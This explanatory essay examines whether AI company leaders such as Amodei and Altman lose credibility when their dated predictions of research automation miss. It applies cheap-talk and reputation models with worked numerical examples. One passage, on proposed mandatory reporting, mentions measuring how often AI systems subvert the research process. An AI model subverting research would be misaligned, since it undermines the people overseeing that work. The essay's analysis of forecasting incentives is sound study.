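# Reputation and AI leaders' dated predictions of research automation

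## What a dated prediction of research automation is, and what could penalize a miss

Leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies regularly predict in public when AI will take over some part of programming, or of AI research itself. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei, whose company makes the Claude models, said on 10 March 2025 that he thought AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months. That October, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said his company's goal was to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Both men have something to gain from sounding confident, and hardly anyone outside their companies could check what they said.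 Economic theory still offers a reason to listen, because a speaker who loses credibility after being wrong has a motive to be careful. Do these speakers lose anything when they are wrong?

### Forecasts, targets and reports of present fact

A dated prediction is a public statement that something will happen by a stated time. It is a miss if, on the most natural reading of the words, the event has not happened by then. Research automation means AI systems doing the coding, experiments and analysis needed to make new AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Amodei's statement was only about code. An automated "researcher" could mean a system that does one of those stages or all of them.

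A dated prediction can be a forecast or a target. A forecast states what the speaker expects to happen, whoever brings it about, while a target is something the speaker's own organisation is working to achieve. A report of present fact is neither, because it is already true or false when it is made. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, made such a report when he said that AI already produced more than 25 percent of the company's new code, though outsiders had no way to check the figure. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, set Pichai's figure beside Amodei's forecast.

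Speakers have far more control over whether they meet a target than over whether a forecast comes true. A company can hit a target by moving staff and computing power onto the project, or by deciding generously what counts. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman said OpenAI wanted a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 and wanted to "define what that means". He presented this as an improvement on endless argument over artificial general intelligence, and a written definition is easier to hold someone to than a slogan. But the company that sets the target also writes the test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". Although this was a report of present fact, the public had to trust OpenAI about as much as it had with the original target.

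A forecast can fail through bad luck. Amodei put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent" for a longer-range claim he made the same evening, that models would match Nobel laureates across many fields in two to four years. Someone who judges the odds perfectly and makes many forecasts at 75 percent will still miss about one in four. Suppose accurate forecasters miss a quarter of the time and careless ones half the time, and an audience initially thinks a speaker is equally likely to be either kind. After one miss, the chance that the speaker is the accurate kind falls from 1/2 to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5), or 1/3. After three misses in a row, it falls to 1/9. One miss should therefore weaken a reputation for competence (the audience's belief that a speaker's expectations are accurate) without destroying it. It is even weaker evidence against a reputation for honesty (the belief that speakers report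 what they really expect), because honest people miss too.

In practice, forecasts and goals get mixed together. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman's statement on the October livestream that "we think it is plausible" OpenAI would have an intern-level assistant by September. That is a cautious forecast. In his post on X the next day, which Kellogg (2025) copied out in *Bluesky Thread*, he wrote of "internal goals". A reporter at The Information credited OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, with a "very specific prediction". If OpenAI had not built the assistant by the end of September 2026, the company could have said it narrowly missed a goal, even if readers remembered the statement as a failed prediction.

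### Cheap talk and the closed laboratory

Economists call statements of this sort cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". The listener cannot check them when they are made. Farrell showed that companies deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one could partly coordinate by such talk, though never completely if their interests conflicted even a little. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, rejected both the view that cheap talk is worthless and the view that free communication generally leads people to efficient outcomes. Its value depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's. The entry *Cheap Talk* in the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics gives the standard result for a single biased expert, which is that only noisy information gets through and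 more bias means more noise.

A small example with invented numbers shows why. A listener knows that a milestone will arrive between 0 and 48 months from now, with every moment equally likely, and wants to plan for the right date. The head of a laboratory knows the date but wants the listener to plan for a date six months too early, because early dates attract money. If the listener took exact dates at face value, a head who knew the milestone was 24 months away would announce 18, so exact dates are not credible. The head can still communicate honestly if she says only "soon" or "late". The listener takes "soon" to mean under 36 months and plans for the middle of that range, 18 months, and plans for 42 on hearing "late". A head who knows the milestone is 36 months away wants the listener to plan for 30, which is 12 months from either plan, so she has no reason to prefer either word. She does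 best with "soon" if the true date is earlier and with "late" if it is later, so she has no reason to mislead the listener. If she instead wanted the listener to plan for a date twelve months too early, the dividing line would move to 48 months, every head would say "soon", and the listener would learn nothing.

The dictionary entry lists remedies for the listener, including asking additional experts. In Amodei's case, a second expert spoke the next day, when Arvind Krishna, chief executive of IBM, said AI could write 20 to 30 percent of code, as Fore reported. But Krishna gave no date, and he has a commercial interest of his own.

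Claims about work inside a laboratory fit the definition of cheap talk unusually well. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop held at a Georgetown University research center, found that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Public benchmarks fill little of the gap. Chan and colleagues point out that these mostly test software engineering, and that nobody knows how well scores translate into real productivity. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) judges the laboratories themselves best placed to see early signs, such as the number of experiments that AI agents run or the share of code changes they write. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps.)

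Even a company that has the data may struggle to interpret it. In November 2026 OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours had doubled since March, from 23 to 46 percent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) noted the company's warning that part of the rise could come from changes in which tasks researchers delegated. If researchers delegate more easy tasks, the rate rises even if the agents have not improved.

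A date sets a time when a prediction can be checked. Repeated-game models of reputation rely on such later checks. In these models, speakers want to be believed again, so the risk of losing credibility gives them a reason to be honest, as verification otherwise would. Amodei described such a penalty himself, saying that if AI progress stalled, people might "spend the next ten years laughing at me".

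### Six conditions for a penalty

A penalty is any loss of credibility, money, staff or customers, or any legal liability, that results from a missed prediction. Suppose a chief executive says in January that AI will run half of her laboratory's experiments by December, and the true share in December is a fifth. The miss damages her reputation and causes her a real loss only if six conditions hold.

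1. The claim has a date. Had she said "before long", no December would ever have come for it. Chan and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, as saying in 2025 that an automated researcher was "a few years away". There is no particular day on which that becomes false.

2. Its terms can be resolved. Resolution is the judgment, by a named party on stated criteria, that a prediction came true or did not. The executive never said what an experiment was. If her company counts each automatic restart of a crashed job, the share comes out at 60 percent, and critics can only complain about the counting. The field's vocabulary makes this easy. Toner and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI that speeds up AI research, which already happens, and reserve "full automation" for research that AI systems drive from end to end. A speaker who says simply that research will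 be "automated" has left room for both.

3. Someone resolves it. Suppose instead that she defined her terms down to the last restart and opened the laboratory's logs to visitors. December passes, and no analyst or reporter bothers to look. The prediction lapses without a verdict.

4. The audience hears. A graduate student does look, and posts the correct figure to 400 readers. The pension fund that bought shares in January, after a front-page story, is not among them. Audiences can also mishear the original claim. Amodei told his audience that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all code. Fore's article quotes him correctly, but a photo caption on the same page drops the "may".

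5. The audience blames the speaker. This time the fund reads the student's post, and learns in the same week that a flood shut the laboratory's chip supplier in June. It puts the miss down to the flood. Speakers can prepare such excuses in advance, and sometimes they are fair: Altman's post conceded that "we may totally fail at this goal".

6. The lost belief costs something. The executive's engineers do blame her, and they no longer believe any date she gives. They stay because the pay is good. Her customers renew because the product works. She has lost belief and nothing else.

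Blame for a missed prediction is harder to assign in AI than in the flood case. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect fast automation and people who expect a plateau can each explain away contrary evidence. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, those who expect a plateau see a limit on its general intelligence, while those who expect fast automation see poor software tools that will soon be replaced. An audience that already shares the speaker's outlook can therefore treat a miss as a delay and keep its opinion of the speaker.

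The date, the terms, the verdict and its reach together determine the detection probability, the chance that the audience recognises a miss. Blame and cost then determine how much that recognition hurts the speaker. If each of the six conditions held 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 26 percent of the time (0.8 to the sixth power). They are surely not independent, since a famous speaker's miss attracts both graders and readers, so the figure is only a guide to how fast the odds shrink as conditions are added.

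### The audiences, and why the dates matter

Investors could penalize a miss by withholding money or paying less for shares. They are an audience for these dates. 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reported that OpenAI restated its March 2028 date on the same day it confidentially filed draft papers for a stock-market listing. The writers doubted that this was a coincidence, though they offered no evidence beyond the timing.

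Employees could leave, and recruits could go elsewhere. Unlike the other audiences, employees can see inside the laboratory, so they can check claims about its work. Customers could leave too, but someone buying a coding tool can try it and has less need of anyone's forecast. Journalists could withhold coverage, or at least mention the last miss when they report the next date. Governments could withhold contracts and refuse to rely on voluntary disclosure, and only they could make disclosure compulsory.

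Safety researchers, who study how AI might cause serious harm, could penalize a miss by no longer treating leaders' dates as evidence. For now, some of them cite these dates. Chan and colleagues open their paper with the expectations of Altman and Hassabis, and Toner and colleagues mention OpenAI's March 2028 goal to show how widespread the idea of automated research is among leading developers. Their report is addressed partly to policymakers and calls for "preparatory action now". It doesn't rely only on OpenAI's date, and its advice is not yet policy, but it can bring a chief executive's date to the people who write rules. Those people have to decide when to act on measures such as reporting requirements, minimum levels of human involvement in research, and regulatory thresholds calibrated to the actual pace of automation, all of which Chan and colleagues mention.

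Predictions that are too early lead to wasted preparation and make the public discount later warnings, including true ones, while predictions that are too late leave governments unready. If every miss drew a harsh penalty, leaders who expected ridicule for honest errors could stop publishing dates, and the public would lose the information along with the exaggeration. Altman defended announcing his goal, despite the risk of failure, as "in the public interest".

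Mandatory measurement of companies' progress would help distinguish honest misses from inflated claims. OpenAI has called for requiring companies to publicly track their progress toward AI that improves itself. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report several of the most informative measures to governments confidentially, with perhaps only industry-wide totals published. These measures include how companies divide their computing power and how often AI systems subvert the research process. Officials could then learn of a company's miss, but its investors and the public could not.

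## Repeated-game models of a reputation for honesty

A leader who speaks once to people she will never address again has no credibility to protect. Economists start with this case because it shows how much an audience can learn from a speaker with a stake in the outcome when no penalty is possible. They then model repeated meetings to work out how much more the audience can learn when the speaker expects to address it again.

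### A single conversation

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who hears the sender's message and then takes an action that affects them both. An equilibrium is a pattern of speaking and listening that neither party could improve on by changing their own behaviour alone. In every equilibrium of the model, the sender in effect divides the possible truths into ranges and reveals only which range the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more alike.

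The head of a laboratory in the earlier example, who wanted listeners to plan for a date six months too early, did this when she said only "soon" or "late". A head with a smaller bias can credibly use more words. With the same invented span of 0 to 48 months, a head who wants listeners to plan for a date three months too early can use three words, which cover the first 28 months, the next 16 and the last 4. A head with a one-month bias can use five, of which the first covers 17.6 months and the last only 1.6. The ranges are widest at the early end, which makes "soon" the least precise word, because she would like to exaggerate in that direction.

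Sobel (2007) explains in *Signaling Games* that cheap talk always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the audience ignores everything the sender says. The sender then has no reason to choose her words carefully, so the audience is right to ignore them. This can happen even if the two sides want the same thing. Cheap talk also conveys nothing if all senders want the same response whatever they know. If job applicants could simply claim to have ability, all of them would, and employers would pay them all the same wage. A chief executive who wants as much investment as possible, whatever the true date of a milestone, is in the same position as the applicants. Her dates carry information only if she has some reason to care whether the audience ends up near the truth, and one such reason is that she expects to speak to it again.

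### The value of being believed again

Suppose a leader speaks every year and gains b each year her audience believes her. In any year she can exaggerate for an extra gain g, but the audience then finds out and never believes her again. The discount factor δ is the value today of a unit of gain next year.

If she is honest for ever, she earns b + δb + δ²b + …, which adds up to b/(1−δ). If she exaggerates now, she earns b + g this year and nothing afterwards. Honesty pays if b/(1−δ) is at least b + g, which simplifies to

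g ≤ δb/(1−δ).

With invented values of b = 1 and δ = 0.8, she stays honest as long as g, the gain from exaggerating, is at most 4, or four years' worth of being believed. With δ = 0.95 the limit rises to 19, and with δ = 0.5 it falls to 1. The discount factor δ also reflects the chance that the relationship will end. If she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that she will leave or the company will fail before next year, δ drops from 0.8 to 0.6 and the limit from 4 to 1.5. A leader who sincerely expects AI to transform the economy within a few years may also put little weight on her standing after that, which would lower δ. A large funding round raises g.

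The inequality relies on the audience's harsh threat never to believe a speaker again after one lie, which Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, trace to the proverb "Fool me once, shame on you." If the truth comes out after each round and both parties are patient enough, the folk theorem implies that almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, including complete honesty. But an audience that stops listening also loses information it could have used. Kivinen and Kuzmics compare it to a parent who has threatened never to believe a child again and doesn't want to carry out the threat. After a lie, both sides would gain by agreeing to start afresh, and a speaker who foresees this has less to fear from lying.

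They then asked how honest the expert can be if the audience will drop any punishment that both sides would rather avoid. In the audience's ideal arrangement, the expert always tells the truth and the audience uses it entirely for its own benefit. A punishment will last only if the audience does at least as well during it as before, and no other arrangement is as good for the audience as its ideal. An expert who gains by lying would therefore face no lasting punishment, so the ideal can't be sustained. The audience can get closer to it by conceding something in normal times and withdrawing the concession after a lie. For example, an investor who funds a laboratory somewhat more generously than its forecasts justify can withdraw the extra money after a missed forecast.

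Their model has one expert and one decision-maker who has no other source of information, like a minister who depends on a senior official. Investors and journalists also depend on laboratories for news of what happens inside them, as the previous section described, so they too have a reason to forgive. But a large, scattered public can't renegotiate as easily as a minister can, so the argument applies best to long-standing relationships, such as the one between a laboratory and its main backers.

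### Friends, enemies and the moment to cash in

The model behind the inequality assumes that the audience knows exactly what the speaker wants. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) drops that assumption. Its listener has to decide whether to trust a speaker who may be a friend with the same interests or an enemy with opposed ones. Words alone can't settle this, so speakers become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. An enemy can do this too, for as long as it serves his interests. Morris summed up this behaviour in *Political Correctness* (2001), writing that the bad adviser sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

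A simplified two-round game with invented numbers shows when an enemy would lie. Half of all speakers are friends, who always report truthfully, and half are enemies. A false report earns an enemy that round's stakes multiplied by the probability the audience assigns to the report being true. A true report earns an enemy nothing, and the audience stops listening once it catches a false one. An enemy always lies in the second round because there is no later round in which to benefit from being trusted. If the second round's stakes, after discounting, are more than twice the first round's, an enemy tells the truth in the first round and lies in the second. If they are less than half the first round's, an enemy lies in the first round.

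When the two stakes are equal, enemies in equilibrium lie in the first round about 59 percent of the time and otherwise wait. If enemies always waited, the audience would believe every first-round report, and an enemy would gain more by lying at once. If enemies always lied at once, a truthful first report would prove that the speaker was a friend, and an enemy would gain more by waiting. In equilibrium, a truthful first report raises the audience's belief that the speaker is a friend from 50 percent to about 71 percent.

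A good record is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it looks, because an enemy waiting for the right moment to lie would have one too. A laboratory that meets a series of small targets has shown less than its record suggests about how it will behave just before a stock-market listing, when predictions of early dates are worth the most. Honest companies also talk about their plans before a listing, so the timing of a claim doesn't show that it is false, but it does give listeners a reason to want more evidence than usual.

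### How far one miss should lower belief

In Sobel's model, a friend doesn't make false reports, so the listener can learn a lot from a single one. Candid people do get dates wrong, so a wrong date is weaker evidence of dishonesty. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the difference.

Suppose that an audience thinks there is a 0.70 chance that a speaker is candid. Candid speakers' dated claims come true 70 percent of the time. Promotional speakers, who choose dates for effect, are right only 40 percent of the time. After one miss, the chance that the speaker is candid is (0.70 × 0.30)/(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.60), or about 0.54. After a second miss it is about 0.37. These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how often candid people are wrong:

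| Share of candid speakers' claims that come true | Belief after one miss | Belief after two misses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 70% | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 40% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

*Starting belief 0.70; promotional speakers' claims come true 40 percent of the time.*

In the last row, audiences learn nothing from a miss, because candid and promotional speakers miss equally often. Nobody has a long record of how often candid insiders get the dates of research automation right, so audiences have to guess that rate, even though it matters most. Someone who thinks the subject is nearly unpredictable can reasonably forgive almost any miss.

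With the 70 and 40 percent figures, a miss halves the odds that the speaker is candid and a success multiplies them by 1.75. If the audience's belief in a speaker's candour starts at 0.70, one miss and one success leave it at 0.67. If the speaker is promotional, it would take about twenty resolved predictions, on average, to lower that belief from 0.70 to 0.05. Few company leaders make that many predictions with clear dates and terms.

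By the same arithmetic, a missed prediction damages a reputation for competence more than a reputation for honesty. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models people delegating work to AI agents and treats honesty and ability as separate parts of the sender's type. The candid speakers in the example can be divided by ability in the same way. Suppose 40 percent of all speakers are candid and well informed and right 80 percent of the time, 30 percent are candid but poorly informed and right 45 percent of the time, and the other 30 percent are promotional and right 40 percent of the time. After one miss, the audience's belief that the speaker is candid falls from 0.70 to 0.58, while its belief that she is both candid and well informed falls from 0.40 to 0.19. The audience has learned mainly to stop relying on her dates, and it still can't tell whether she believed them.

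### Announcing an intention and keeping it

So far the speaker has been reporting on something outside her control, but a target is closer to a promise. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) models a reputation for keeping one's word. It cites the bank First Boston in the early 1990s, where Archibald Cox Jr. went back on a promise of high bonuses. Key staff, who could see for themselves that he had broken his word, left in large numbers for the rival bank Merrill Lynch.

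In the model, a patient player such as a firm deals with a long series of customers, each of whom buys only once. In each round, the firm privately learns its costs and available actions, announces what it intends to do, and then acts at the same time as the customer. Later customers can see whether the firm kept its word in each past round. An honest firm always does what it announced, though it considers profit when choosing what to announce. An opportunistic firm can announce one thing and do another.

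Their worked example has a firm that can make a high-quality or a low-quality product. A customer who trusts the firm gains 2 from high quality and loses 2 from low quality. A trusted firm earns 2 from low quality, while high quality earns it 1 when costs are low and loses it 1 when they are high. Ideally, the firm would promise high quality only when costs were low, and customers would believe it. If costs are low three-quarters of the time, the firm would earn 1 in those rounds and 0 in the others, an average of 0.75 per round. Without announcements, a firm might have to build a reputation for always making high-quality products, even when costs were high, and would average only 0.5. A reputation for honesty is worth more because it lets the firm adapt to circumstances.

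Fudenberg and colleagues proved that a sufficiently patient firm is guaranteed nearly this ideal payoff in every equilibrium if customers think that, in any round, each action has a small chance of being the only one available to the firm. A contractor who falls ill can't do high-quality work that day, and a factory facing an inspection can't risk low quality. If such constraints force the firm to produce high quality in 1 percent of rounds and low quality in another 1 percent, a patient firm is guaranteed a payoff of at least 0.725 in the example.

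The condition matters because an honest firm will sometimes have no choice except high quality and will have to announce it, so customers can never treat a promise of high quality as proof of dishonesty. Whenever customers doubt the firm and it keeps its word, their belief in its honesty rises. This can happen only a limited number of times before they trust it.

That limit can be high. If customers start with a 0.70 belief that the firm is honest and each constraint applies 1 percent of the time, the formula in the proof allows up to 72 rounds of doubt. If each applies 10 percent of the time, the limit falls to 7 rounds, but the guaranteed payoff falls to 0.5, no more than the firm could get without announcements. These are upper bounds, and customers could start believing the firm much sooner.

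### When honest speakers avoid bold claims

Fudenberg and colleagues showed that even an honest firm can earn nothing, however patient it is, if every action is always open to it. In one equilibrium of their example, customers believe that only an opportunist would promise high quality. The honest firm knows this, so it announces and makes low quality, and nobody buys. The belief survives because no honest firm ever makes the promise that would disprove it. The proof shows that an audience's suspicion of bold claims can sustain itself, but not that this equilibrium is likely.

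Morris reached a related result for advisers who report what they know, where a good adviser has the same aims as the listener and a bad one always pushes in one direction. Suppose the question is whether research automation will come early or late, and the listener thinks the two equally likely. Good advisers receive information that is right 80 percent of the time and report it truthfully. Bad advisers always say "early". The listener starts out 70 percent sure that a particular adviser is good. If she says "late", the listener knows she is good. If she says "early" and is wrong, the listener's confidence that she is good falls to 32 percent. If she says "early" and is right, it still falls slightly, to 65 percent, because bad advisers say "early" more often than good ones.

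A good adviser who cares enough about being heard later may therefore say "late" when she believes "early". Morris found that if this concern is strong enough, advisers convey no information in any equilibrium. He also identified two benefits. Bad advisers moderate their claims to protect their reputations, and listeners learn who the bad advisers are. Either of these benefits or the loss of information from good advisers can be the largest effect.

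One worry is that harsh penalties for missed dates would discourage leaders from publishing them. In Morris's model, information can be lost even before anyone misses a date, because the audience already associates early dates with promotion. A cautious laboratory that privately expects fast progress might then give no date, and the public would hear mostly from less cautious laboratories.

### Speakers who dislike lying to different degrees

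Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, replaced the honest type, who never lies, with speakers who have a psychological cost of lying that varies from person to person and that only the speaker knows. In each round the speaker learns whether the state is high or low and recommends a high or a low action to a new listener, who can see all past recommendations and how things turned out. The speaker always wants the listener to take the high action and gets a payoff of 1 when that happens. The listener wants to take it only when the state is high, which happens less than half the time.

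If the state is high in 30 percent of rounds, a speaker who always told the truth would get the high action 30 percent of the time. A listener will follow a "high" recommendation if it is right at least half the time, so a speaker who could bind himself to a fixed policy would say "high" in all the high rounds and in an equal number of low ones, and would get the high action 60 percent of the time. If each high action is worth 1 to the speaker, a patient speaker who cannot bind himself and has no cost of lying can average at most 0.30 when listeners know he has no such cost. If listeners think his lying cost might be as high as 0.5, his maximum rises to 0.49, and if they think it might be as high as 0.9, it rises to 0.58. Pei found that for very patient speakers, the maximum depends on the highest cost that listeners consider possible and not on how likely they think it is.

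Speakers reach these payoffs by lying, which lowers their reputation, and then telling the truth for a while to rebuild it. A speaker's reputation can survive one exposed lie because all types lie some of the time while listeners are still learning about the speaker, though the most scrupulous type lies least. Pei also considered "ethical" speakers, whose aversion to lying outweighs anything they could gain from it. The possibility that a speaker is extremely scrupulous can make unscrupulous speakers worse off. Moderately ethical speakers can then do well by imitating an extremely scrupulous one, so they lie less often, and the lies of unscrupulous speakers are more likely to give them away.

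These are the highest payoffs speakers could reach, and many worse equilibria exist. But Pei's result weakens the common inference that leaders who are widely believed even after several exaggerations must have fooled a careless audience. Their listeners may know they sometimes exaggerate and still find their claims worth following.

### Laboratory targets and the models' assumptions

The model of announced intentions fits targets better than it fits forecasts. OpenAI set out to build its research intern itself and, like the firm in the model, knew more than outsiders about what was feasible. Amodei's forecast about code covered what programmers elsewhere would do, so he couldn't keep it like a promise. In Sobel's and Pei's models, speakers already know the truth when they speak, so these models fit a statement about how much of a company's code AI writes today better than they fit either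 kind of dated prediction.

Research targets differ from the firm's promises because an honest laboratory may be unable to do what it announced. Fudenberg and colleagues also modeled this case, with an honest player who speaks before knowing which actions will be possible and breaks its word only when it has to. Their guarantee still holds if such failures are very rare and each type of player makes every possible announcement at least occasionally by accident. Altman conceded that OpenAI might "totally fail" at its goal, which suggests that he didn't consider failure very unlikely. When honest laboratories fail often, a broken target is weak evidence of dishonesty, as the table above illustrates.

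The guarantee also depends on a reliable record of which promises the player kept. Fudenberg and colleagues assume that later customers may know the details of only a limited number of past rounds, because they had in mind retail markets in developing economies, where details get lost. AI companies' past statements are easy to look up, but it is harder to agree on whether they came true. OpenAI, for example, used its own measurements to judge that it had reached the intern goal.

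In most of these models, each round is also independent of the last. But research automation is one long process, and OpenAI's intern goal was a step towards its March 2028 goal of an automated researcher. If the intern goal had slipped, even an audience that fully trusted Altman's honesty would have had reason to expect the 2028 goal to slip too.

The theorems about patient players also need many rounds. OpenAI's two dated goals are 18 months apart. At that pace, the 72 rounds of doubt that the firm example allows would take 108 years, and even 7 rounds would take more than 10 years.

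## Models in which a missed prediction goes unpunished

A leader will stay honest only if her gain from exaggerating satisfies g ≤ δb/(1−δ). This condition assumes that her audience always finds out within a year and never believes her again. If the audience sometimes misses the exaggeration, takes longer to notice it, or eventually forgives her, smaller gains are enough to make her exaggerate, and economists have modelled how much smaller.

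### Noisy information

In Sobel's game of friends and enemies, speakers know the truth, so one false statement exposes an enemy. Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992) gives speakers imperfect information. Honest insiders are then sometimes wrong, so dishonest ones can pass off lies as honest mistakes. Gelsomini later described these insiders as able to make false announcements and trade on the mispricing. Benabou and Laroque concluded that opportunists can manipulate markets repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". Morris considered an adviser with perfect information. If she cares enough about later rounds, there is an equilibrium in which even a biased adviser tells the truth, because the audience would treat any wrong report as proof of bias.

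Noise in an insider's private information helps hide her lies, and occasional lies are much safer than frequent ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insider's information about whether a laboratory will meet a date is right 70 percent of the time. An honest insider reports it unchanged, while an opportunist reverses it for half of her predictions, so that they come true 50 percent of the time. If the audience starts out 70 percent sure that she is honest, it needs about 43 resolved predictions, on average, before it is only 5 percent sure. If she reverses her information for only one prediction in five, her predictions come true 62 percent of the time, and the audience needs about 260. She lies 40 percent as often, but each prediction gives the audience only a sixth as much evidence against her.

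A single miss can't show whether a forecaster was unlucky or opportunistic, so evidence of opportunism has to come from the pattern of errors. Honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth, while opportunists' errors should lean towards the side that benefits them. A run of AI dates that all proved too early, from people who were raising money at the time, would fit opportunism, but sincere optimism would produce the same pattern. To separate the two, an outsider would need the laboratory's internal plans, to check whether its hiring and budgets assumed later dates than its leader announced. Share sales are another sign to look for, since the opportunists in Benabou and Laroque's model profit by trading. Benabou and Laroque concluded that restrictions on insiders' trading may be needed where nobody can easily verify what insiders say.

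### Beliefs that have settled

An opportunist who is never fully exposed can still lose her reputation gradually. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2003, published in *Econometrica* in 2004), Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved that this must happen in a wide class of games. They also noted that in the equilibria Benabou and Laroque studied, the speaker eventually reveals her type.

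Their example can be applied to predictions. A leader chooses her dates carefully or carelessly, and the audience relies on them or ignores them. If the audience relies on them, she earns 2 for care and 3 for carelessness. If it ignores them, she earns 0 for care and 1 for carelessness. She therefore always earns 1 more by being careless, while the audience gains by relying on her only if she is careful. If they interact only once, she is careless, the audience ignores her, and she earns 1. If they interact many times, the audience sees only an imperfect sign of her care, such as whether the date came true. If dates come true 90 percent of the time with care and 30 percent without, a patient leader can average at most 1.83. If the rates are 80 and 40 percent, the sign is less reliable and she can average at most 1.5.

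These figures apply when the audience knows that she is an ordinary, self-interested person. If it thinks she might be someone who is always careful, a patient leader can average close to 2 by behaving like such a person for a long time. Cripps and colleagues showed that she can't keep this up for ever. As the audience's belief settles, one more outcome hardly changes it. By the earlier arithmetic, a miss that lowers a belief of 0.70 in a speaker's candour to 0.54 lowers one of 0.99 only to 0.98. A trusted leader can therefore give a few careless dates with little damage to her reputation, but the damage adds up, and the audience eventually learns that she is ordinary. If it could see her care directly, her first lapse would reveal this, and the fear of that could keep her careful indefinitely.

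Morris found a similar pattern in a model of a biased adviser. In his example, her information is right 75 percent of the time, and the second of two rounds matters ten times as much to her as the first. She misleads most often when her reputation is very high or very low, because one report won't change it much. If the two rounds matter equally, she gives her preferred answer every time, whatever her reputation.

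The theorem of Cripps and colleagues concerns the very long run and does not establish how fast trust fades. Even when a leader's record is short, her admirers and sceptics may start out with settled views that a single miss would barely change. If so, misses by the most trusted and the least trusted leaders would cause little stir, and misses by people with short or mixed records would cause more. Confidence in a long-serving leader would also drift down without any one miss to explain it. Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations can matter in the long run if something keeps renewing the audience's uncertainty, for example if the speaker's type can change. A new chief executive would renew that uncertainty and give listeners reason to take notice of misses again.

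### Misses that nobody records

Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, study a speaker whose audience relies on a public score instead of a full history. Their example is a seller of refurbished phones on an online marketplace, where buyers see the seller's claim and a reputation score. A laboratory that regularly reports on a project can stand in for the seller. The laboratory says so when the project is on schedule, and when the project is behind, it either admits the delay or claims to be on schedule. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is meant to measure how often the laboratory admits bad news.

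After each admission, the score r moves a fraction ρ of the way towards 1. After each false claim that somebody detects, it moves the same fraction of the way towards 0. It stays where it is after an undetected false claim, and also after good news. Let u be the share of bad-news periods in which the laboratory lies, and γ the probability that somebody detects a lie. In an average bad-news period, admissions raise the score by ρ(1−u)(1−r) and detected lies lower it by ργur. The score comes to rest where the two are equal:

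(1−u)(1−r) = γur, which gives r = (1−u)/((1−u) + γu).

Arcaklioglu and Eksin's first lemma gives the same expression. If the laboratory lies half the time and outsiders detect a quarter of the lies, then over 100 bad-news periods the record contains 50 admissions and 12.5 detected lies. The score is 50/62.5, or 0.8, although the laboratory's true rate of honesty is 0.5. The share of periods that bring bad news doesn't appear in the formula, because it affects only how fast the score reaches this value. With the same detection rate, the gap between score and honesty is widest for a laboratory that lies two-thirds of the time, which scores 0.67 when its honesty is 0.33.

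Selective publicity can make forecasters look more accurate than they are, even when their missed predictions were not lies. Suppose a company publicises every prediction that comes true, and outsiders notice only a quarter of those that don't. A leader who is right half the time would then appear to be right 80 percent of the time.

Arcaklioglu and Eksin assume that the audience takes the score at face value. They don't explain how it would come to do that or claim that doing so is an equilibrium. They then compare this audience with one that knows the detection rate and corrects for it. Suppose the laboratory is on schedule in 30 periods out of 100, and investors gain as much from backing a true claim as they lose from backing a false one. Under the paper's rule for how people respond, the share of investors who back a claim then equals the probability they assign to it being true. An honest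 laboratory claims to be on schedule only in those 30 periods and everyone believes it, so it gets 30 periods of full backing.

A laboratory that lies half the time makes the claim in 65 periods. Investors who take its score of 0.8 at face value think each claim is 68 percent likely to be true, and the laboratory gets the equivalent of 44 periods of backing. Investors who correct for undetected lies infer from the score that the lying rate is one half. They believe each claim with probability 0.46, and backing returns to 30 periods, the same as honesty would have earned, because the lower belief in each claim cancels the gain from making more claims. Arcaklioglu and Eksin proved that, when the score adjusts slowly, no way of managing it beats both constant honesty and constant lying against investors who make the correction. The gain from managing credibility comes entirely from investors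 who do not correct for undetected lies.

An audience can also fail to punish false claims without being fooled. Suppose investors gain three times as much from backing a true claim as they lose from backing a false one. They know that a laboratory that always claims to be on schedule is telling them nothing, but 56 percent of them back it anyway. An honest laboratory still gets only 30 periods' worth of backing. Venture capital investors could easily be in this position, because they can lose no more than their stake and may earn many times as much. If they kept backing a laboratory after a missed date, that would show that they still thought the bet was good, but not whether they believed the next date.

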